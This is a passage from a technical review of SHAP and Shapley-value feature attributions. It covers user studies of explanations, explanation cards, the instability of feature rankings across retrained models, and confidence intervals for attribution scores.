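Anyone who can run the model can change the feature and see how the output changes. In the loan example, evaluating the two models at an income of 55 gives 55 for model A and 45 for model B, which shows the effect of a raise of 5.

Checking a whole range takes more evaluations and some knowledge of how fast the output can change. Suppose the output can change by at most one unit per unit of the feature, and a user wants to know whether raising the feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01 or more. If the output changes that much at some point, it must also differ from its present value at every point less than 0.01 away. Five evaluations spaced 0.01 apart will therefore always detect the change. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate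 that detecting such a change more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 random evaluations.

Like interventional values, direct queries may involve off-distribution inputs, and they don't account for how one change in the world causes others, as when earning more means changing jobs. The people affected by a decision also usually can't run the model themselves, so they depend on the provider to run the right query.

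When the user has a specific change to the input in mind, *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) divides the resulting change in the model's output among the features and separates their individual effects from their interactions. This suits recourse better than a comparison with the average, but a single query to the model is enough to find the effect of the whole change.

### How people use the scores

Early studies gave little reason to think that users understand SHAP values well. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Kaur and colleagues observed and surveyed data scientists. Many misunderstood the SHAP software's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. In 2019, Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct. And in 2018, Passi and Jackson described a company where managers declared a model useful as soon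 as they saw that its most important features matched their intuitions.

The largest recent study, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. In it, 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases and decided whether each was risky. The study used eight versions of the Shapley value that differed only in how they filled in absent features, and it also included some cases without an explanation. A trained network similar to FastSHAP estimated the scores.

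The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. Accuracy and confidence are relative to having no explanation, and clarity is relative to the average explanation. The last column shows how often the network and a long KernelSHAP run ranked the same feature as most important.

| How absent features are filled in | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity | Same top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 90% |
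| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 83% |
| Uniform random values | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 86% |
| Interventional, whole rows | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 80% |
| Interventional, separate columns | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 82% |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 63% |
| Nearby inputs with a different outcome | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 53% |
| Rows with selected outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 90% |

None of the versions reliably improved accuracy. The abstract reports that explanations consistently increased confidence, but the text singles out only three versions: the one using average values, the conditional one, and the one using nearby inputs with a different outcome. The last two increased confidence the most even though the network estimated their scores least accurately, so people evidently can't tell whether the scores they see are right.

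The study can't rule out a moderate benefit, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.8 to 1.7 for the version with the best accuracy. In addition, participants judged whether cases were risky, which is a different task from predicting the effect of changing a feature.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also tested some standard measures of explanation quality, such as how quickly the model becomes uncertain after someone removes the top-ranked features. Better results on these measures weren't associated with higher clarity or confidence. Researchers who use such measures to choose an explanation method therefore can't assume that people will find it clearer.

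Legal uses raise similar doubts. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts about explanations under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Their opinions of a SHAP plot ranged from "somewhat useful" to "too difficult for me", and two thought it could mislead people. Some thought it could still help customers who want to contest a decision by showing them where to inquire further. This use is more modest than predicting the effect of a change, and the theorems above don't rule it out.

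### Explanation cards and checklists

If scores alone can't support the conclusions readers draw from them, providers could supply the missing information. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes cards that present an explanation together with the conclusions it does and doesn't support.

In their main SHAP example, a doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease. The patient is 43, and age has a score of −0.22. The doctor might draw three conclusions that aren't safe. The first is that similar patients have similar scores. After seeing a chart of many patients in which the score for age is negative at 43 and zero at 53, the doctor might also conclude that this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53, or that predicted risk rises with age in general.

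The chart can mislead even if its points form a perfect line. Suppose f = 2u − 3uw, where u and w are independent and average zero. The Shapley value of u is 2u − 1.5uw. For patients with w = 1, this is 0.5u, so their points on the chart for u form a rising line. But the model's output for these patients is −u, which falls as u rises. The rest of the effect is in the score of w, which is −1.5u and doesn't appear in the chart for u.

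To detect this, the card's author takes the 50 patients most similar to the one in question, varies each patient's age while keeping the other features fixed, and reruns the model. The card shows the largest and smallest resulting changes in the prediction as two dotted lines around the chart. If the lines are close together, the doctor can read the chart as an approximate guide to the effect of age for these patients. If they are far apart, the card includes a warning that the chart doesn't show how the prediction changes with age.

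A card for a rejected loan applicant is easier to follow. Its advice is to open a savings account and save at least 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice remains valid only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a change of job or in the number of dependants might alter the decision.

Günther and colleagues suggest that the cards could help providers comply with the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret their output. These rules apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027 and to those built into regulated products from August 2028.

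The cards are a sensible response to the theorems, but they make SHAP look less necessary, because their dotted lines come from rerunning the model, as in a direct query. A doctor who only wants to know the effect of a patient's age could look at that patient's reruns and ignore the scores. The lines cover only the 50 patients examined, so another patient could fall outside them. Nobody has yet tested whether the cards reduce misreadings, and Günther and colleagues leave that to future studies. Explanations can raise confidence without improving decisions, and a more detailed explanation could do the same.

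In 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item reporting checklist meant to make researchers who publish attributions state the assumptions behind their scores, including the value function and the reference input. Sarpong and Commey also warn that attributions describe causes only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. But full reporting doesn't make a score predict the effect of changing a feature. In the opening example, the score of +2 is misleading even though the reader knows the model's average output and the distribution of x.

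Researchers should measure how often scores in trained models give the wrong direction for the effect of changing a feature. They should test changes of several sizes and use the best available rule for interpreting the scores. They should also ask people to predict the effects of specific changes, and compare the accuracy of those who see SHAP values, an explanation card, the results of direct queries, or only the prediction. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) is a useful template for such studies because it varies how correct an attribution is and tests how well people can then predict the model's output.

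## Whether scores survive retraining and resampling

Retraining a model with a different random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, may change which feature gets the highest score. Whether this is a fault in the explanation depends on what the reader wants to know.

A rejected loan applicant wants to know why the bank's model rejected them, so if the bank retrains the model and the new one relies on other features, the scores should change too. But a medical researcher may use the scores to learn which measurements predict a disease. The disease doesn't depend on the random seed used in training, so if equally accurate models give different scores, the scores from any one of them are an unreliable guide. They are also unreliable for a company that wants to know what its training procedure usually produces.

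### Why equally good models disagree

Suppose the outcome is u + w plus noise, where u and w each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.98. The signal, u + w, has a variance of 3.96. A model that returns 2u differs from the signal by w − u, which has a variance of 0.04, about 1% of the signal's. A model that returns 2w is equally accurate. Interventional Shapley values assign all the credit to u in the first model and to w in the second. A small random difference in training, such as which rows a tree samples, can therefore reverse the ranking while barely changing the predictions.

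Conditional values narrow the gap between the scores of u and w, but the two features still swap ranks between the models. If u and w are normally distributed and we divide the variance of the model's output between them, u receives 2.08 and w receives 1.92 in the first model, and these scores are swapped in the second. Each score changes by only 0.16, even though the ranking is completely reversed.

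### Faithful, stable and complete rankings

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that a ranking of features can't have all three of these properties when models disagree:

- Faithful: it places one feature above another whenever the model's scores do.
- Stable: it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- Complete: it orders every pair of features. This is unrelated to the efficiency axiom, which some papers also call completeness.

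To prove this, suppose one model scores u above w and another scores w above u. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say u above w. If the ranking is stable, it keeps this order for both models. But a faithful ranking would put w above u for the second model, which is a contradiction.

Caraker and colleagues verified the theorem in Lean, a proof-checking language. The theorem applies to any attribution method and requires only that two models rank a pair of features differently. Correlation between the features makes such disagreements likely. If two features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, each is equally likely to rank first.

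The paper extends this coin-toss result to all correlated features, but its proof applies only to interchangeable ones, and some correlated pairs in its own data don't fit the broader claim. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped order 48% of the time. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, swapped only 2% of the time because one feature was clearly more important. In Lending Club loan data, all three correlated pairs kept a stable order.

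An explanation of a single model doesn't need to be stable, so the theorem is no objection to such explanations. Caraker and colleagues sometimes overlook this, as when they write that an audit for proxy discrimination depends on the random seed and not on the model's actual reliance on a protected attribute. But changing the seed changes what the model relies on, and an auditor needs to know about the model in use.

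In the simulation of loan decisions, the main reason given to 43% of rejected applicants would have depended on which of 25 models the lender used. Each reason could be correct for the model it explains. But the result is evidence against a lender's claim that, for example, low salary is the main reason for rejections whatever model it trains.

### How common the problem is

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted tree models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets and ranked each model's features by mean absolute SHAP value. They called a dataset unstable if it had at least one pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5 whose order in more than 10% of the models differed from the majority order. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

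A dataset counts if it has even one unstable pair, so datasets with many features have more chances to count, and the survey doesn't measure what share of rankings is unreliable. The paper calls 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models can miss real instability, but they can also produce false alarms. A pair that reverses in 5% of models in the long run has a 7.5% chance of reversing in at least three out of 20. With 30 such pairs, if they were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is about 90%.

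Differences between models, not sampling error in the scores, seem to cause most of the instability. On the breast cancer data, 87% of feature pairs were unstable across 20 neural networks. Repeating KernelSHAP on one network with different background rows made only 11% unstable, and using more background rows reduced this to 4%.

A ranking that stays the same across seeds may still change with the training data. Without random sampling of rows or columns, the tree-building software gave identical rankings for all 50 seeds, but training on different subsets of the rows still made 45 of the 435 pairs unstable.

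### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH, which trains at least 25 models and averages each feature's mean absolute SHAP value across them. If the averages of two features differ by less than 1.96 standard errors, the analyst reports a tie, which gives up completeness. The deployed model doesn't change, but the averaged scores describe the training procedure and may not fit that model.

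According to the paper's summary, 25 models will reduce reversals to below 1%, but its results vary. The rate was below 1% in one simulation, 3% to 4% in another, 16% for one pair of features in credit card data, and 29.8% for the two tumour measurements. The tumour rate fell to zero with 50 models, but only 50 were available, so every group of 50 was presumably the same. The paper's own formula requires about 120 models to reduce the error rate for this pair to 5%.

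Averaging scores across models can't by itself give two interchangeable features a stable order, because the difference between their averages is as likely to be positive as negative, no matter how many models one trains. The statistical test produces the ties, and a tie means only that the evidence is too weak to order the features. If all the models are trained on the same data, the averages can also reflect chance patterns in that data.

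### How large the differences are

The theorem doesn't specify how far apart the scores of two correlated features will be. To estimate this for gradient-boosted trees, Caraker and colleagues add two main assumptions: a feature's importance is proportional to the number of splits that use it, and the feature that the first tree splits on absorbs the information it shares with the others. Under these assumptions, this feature's score is 1/(1 − ρ²) times that of a correlated feature, where ρ is their correlation.

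At a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts a ratio of 5.3 in the number of splits. The measured ratio was 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees of depth three. Adding a fitted constant makes the formula match the single-split trees fairly well. But even in these trees, the importance per split varied by about 35% between features, and in trees of depth six it varied by about 66%. The paper therefore treats its formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions.

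For random forests, whose trees don't build on one another, it predicts that the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. Either of two interchangeable features would still be equally likely to rank higher, but their order would hardly matter because their scores would be almost equal.

### Confidence intervals for average scores

Statisticians estimate a feature's average score from a sample and attach a confidence interval. Coverage is the proportion of repeated samples whose interval contains the true average, and it should be 95% for a 95% interval.

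Whitehouse and colleagues construct intervals for the mean absolute and mean squared interventional SHAP values. To explain the world rather than a fitted model, they define these values for the ideal prediction function, which gives the average outcome for every combination of features. Substituting a fitted model for this function introduces a bias that usually shrinks too slowly for an ordinary interval to be valid. Their method adds separate corrections for errors in the fitted model and in the estimated SHAP values, so that small errors largely cancel. The mean absolute value also needs smoothing, because the absolute value function has a sharp corner at zero.

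The proof requires bounded outcomes and sufficiently accurate estimates from separate data. It also requires that the mixed rows used to compute interventional values are not too rare in real data. Specifically, the ratio of the mixed rows' density to the real density must have a finite moment of some order q above 2. Exact copies of a feature violate this condition. Two normally distributed features meet it only if their correlation is below 1/q in absolute value, which rules out correlations of 0.5 or more in absolute value. The intervals might still work at those correlations, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

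The experiments by Whitehouse and colleagues measure the error of the estimated SHAP values, not the coverage of the intervals. Gnasso (2026) provides some evidence on coverage in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, which constructs similar intervals for both value functions. In a simulation with 500 rows and two features correlated at 0.8, the interventional intervals had at least 90% coverage.

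Gnasso mainly studies conditional values. The game divides the variance of a model's output, and a coalition is worth more if its features predict that output better. The theorem requires continuous features and a good estimate of how they depend on one another. The simulations treat the model as fixed, so their coverage figures reflect the limited number of rows but not the effects of retraining.

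With independent features, coverage was between 91% and 96%. With two correlated features, it fell as the correlation rose:

| Correlation | Coverage for x₁ | Coverage for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 68% |

At a correlation of 0.9, increasing the data from 500 rows to 2,000 reduced coverage for x₁ from 76% to 46%. The reported standard error fell from 0.29 to 0.15, but the actual spread of the estimates only fell from 0.51 to 0.46. Gnasso attributes this to the difficulty of estimating the dependence between nearly identical features, and maintains that the estimates still converge because their average error approaches zero. But if their spread stops shrinking, individual estimates aren't getting closer to the truth.

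Sampling orders may be a simpler explanation. In this simulation, x₁ adds 8.41 if it joins before x₂ and 0.76 if it joins after. The method splits the data into three parts and samples 30 orders for each. If all rows in a part share the same 30 orders, this sampling alone gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 0.40, however many rows there are. Combining this with the reported standard errors gives predicted spreads of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.43 for 500, 1,000 and 2,000 rows, close to the observed 0.51, 0.46 and 0.46. Gnasso found that sampling more orders made no difference, but tested this only with independent features, where the order doesn't matter. Drawing new orders for each row might therefore solve much of the problem.

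### Reading a ranking with an interval

Suppose five retrained models give these importance scores to income and debt:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 9 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Debt | 2 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Difference | 7 | −5 | 5 | −3 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who saw only the first model would conclude that income is more than four times as important as debt. Across the models, the average difference is only 1, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.3 to 7.3, so we can't tell whether one feature usually matters more or the two are equally important. If the true average and spread matched those in the table, Caraker and colleagues' formula would require 71 models to reduce the chance of misranking the two averages to 5%. The scores of income and debt add up to 11 in every model, so their combined importance is much more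 certain than their order.

Gnasso's analysis of California house prices includes a similar case. Latitude ranks second with a score of 1.70 and longitude third with 1.66, in billions of squared dollars. Their intervals are 1.50 to 1.90 and 1.52 to 1.80, so the data don't support ranking one above the other. Median income is clearly first, with an interval of 4.50 to 5.34. These intervals don't account for retraining, which could make the order of latitude and longitude even less certain.

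### A reliability score for explanations

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a single number for stability, the Explanation Reliability Index. It equals 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between an explanation and the explanations produced after small changes. One version of the index compares explanations from models with different seeds or at different stages of training. Other versions compare explanations before and after adding noise to the input, introducing redundant features or shifting the data. They report that Shapley-based and gradient-based methods were often unstable, while measures of statistical dependence between features and outputs, such as mutual information, were more reliable.

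The index is hard to interpret without knowing how it measures distance. With straight-line distance, the first two models in the table are 8.5 apart, which gives an index of 0.11. Expressing the same scores in thousands would raise the index to 0.99. Distances that ignore scale avoid this dependence on units.

A high index also doesn't mean an explanation is correct. A method that gave every model the same scores would get a perfect 1, and one that accurately reflected a change in the model would get a lower index. Sengupta and colleagues intend the index to complement tests of accuracy, and note that mutual information doesn't explain individual predictions.

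Researchers should test the coverage of confidence intervals when features are correlated, varying the seed, the training data, and both together. Users would then know which kinds of variation an interval includes. Surveys of instability should report how much the scores change as well as how often the ranking changes.
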